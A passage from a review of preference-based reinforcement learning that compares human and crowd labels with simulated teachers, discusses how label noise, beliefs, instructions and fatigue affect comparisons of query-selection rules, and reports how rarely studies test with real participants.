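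Keeping only the labels that people agree on can do more harm than good. Metcalf and colleagues tested this with the first round by training on the 100 pairs with the most agreement, the 100 with the least and 100 chosen at random. On the walking task, the scores were 0.56, 0.49 and 0.87 respectively. Random selection also scored highest on standing, but the pairs with the most agreement did slightly better on running.

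Crowd labels also worked well in Yuan and colleagues' fixed-dataset experiments on five Atari games, where agents trained on them scored higher on average than agents trained on simulated labels. The gap was large on Breakout (33.5 against 3.0) and Qbert (11,302 against 8,171), but small enough on the other three games to be due to chance. Scores from simulated labels are therefore not an upper limit on what agents can score with human labels.

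These studies compare teachers, not rules for selecting queries. Metcalf and colleagues chose every query by disagreement, so their results don't show whether switching to human teachers would change how disagreement ranks against uniform sampling, though there are good reasons to think it could.

The most important reason is that people are more likely to err on some pairs than on others. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models this with a function that gives each pair its own probability of a wrong answer. That probability may be high because the clips are similar or because an important detail is hard to notice. A teacher that errs 10% of the time on every pair is the special case in which the function is constant.

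Suppose people get 5% of easy pairs and 35% of close pairs wrong. One rule selects 100 pairs to label, 20 of them close, and another selects 100 pairs, 80 of them close. The first set of labels will contain about 11 errors and the second about 29. A simulated teacher with a constant error rate of 10% would make about 10 errors in each set, so testing with it would make the rule that prefers close pairs look better than it should. The experiment by Metcalf and colleagues probably understates this effect because it used the majority answer of 50 people, while most projects ask one person.

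*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a human study in which people's beliefs about an agent's abilities significantly affected their preferences. For example, if a clip ends with a robot leaning far forward, people may see the start of a fast stride if they think the robot is skilled, or the start of a fall if they think it is clumsy. The study also found that simple interventions could change these beliefs, so a comparison of strategies should give all participants the same description of the agent.

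People should also get the same question and training under every selection rule. Most simulated teachers add up the reward within each clip, but people may judge a clip by its regret, which is how far the behaviour fell short of the best possible choices. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) randomly assigned people to different training or question wording to test whether either could make their answers follow one of these models more closely. If the instructions differed between two selection rules, the comparison couldn't separate the effect of the rules from that of the instructions.

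Unlike simulated teachers, people may answer less carefully towards the end of a session. In Kharyal and colleagues' study, participants who gave 100 ratings per task reported a low workload, averaging 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7, but they judged one clip at a time. Comparing many near-identical pairs could be more tiring. When the pool is fixed, the project can mix queries from different rules in random order so that tiredness affects each rule equally. Repeating a few pairs both early and late in the session, with the clips in the opposite order, would show whether people become less consistent.

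### How often researchers test with people

Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues say that research on learning from few labels often uses synthetic feedback because user studies are costly and complex. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object in *Decomposition and Foresight* that a real unsolved problem has no simulated teacher, because nobody has written the reward function such a teacher needs.

Muslimani and Taylor surveyed 45 studies of preference learning published between 2012 and 2024 and found that fewer than half tested their algorithms on people other than the authors. They list 22 studies with such tests and 23 without, but one paper appears in both groups, so the true share could be exactly half. They excluded preprints, purely theoretical papers and work on language models.

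Most of the tests with outside participants were small. Eighteen of the 22 studies reported the number of participants, which ranged from 4 to 143 with a median of 19. Only 41% of the studies with human participants included non-experts, and none described the participants in enough detail. Muslimani and Taylor's own study had 16 participants, most with a background in AI. Their method did significantly better than PEBBLE on both tasks, in either learning speed or final performance.

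Much of the evidence about query selection comes from PEBBLE, SURF, RUNE and QPA, none of which were tested with outside participants. Metcalf and colleagues add that earlier papers with human feedback tended to test only the newly proposed method. Such a test can show that people can train the agent, but showing that the selection rule helped them requires a second set of labels from uniformly drawn queries.
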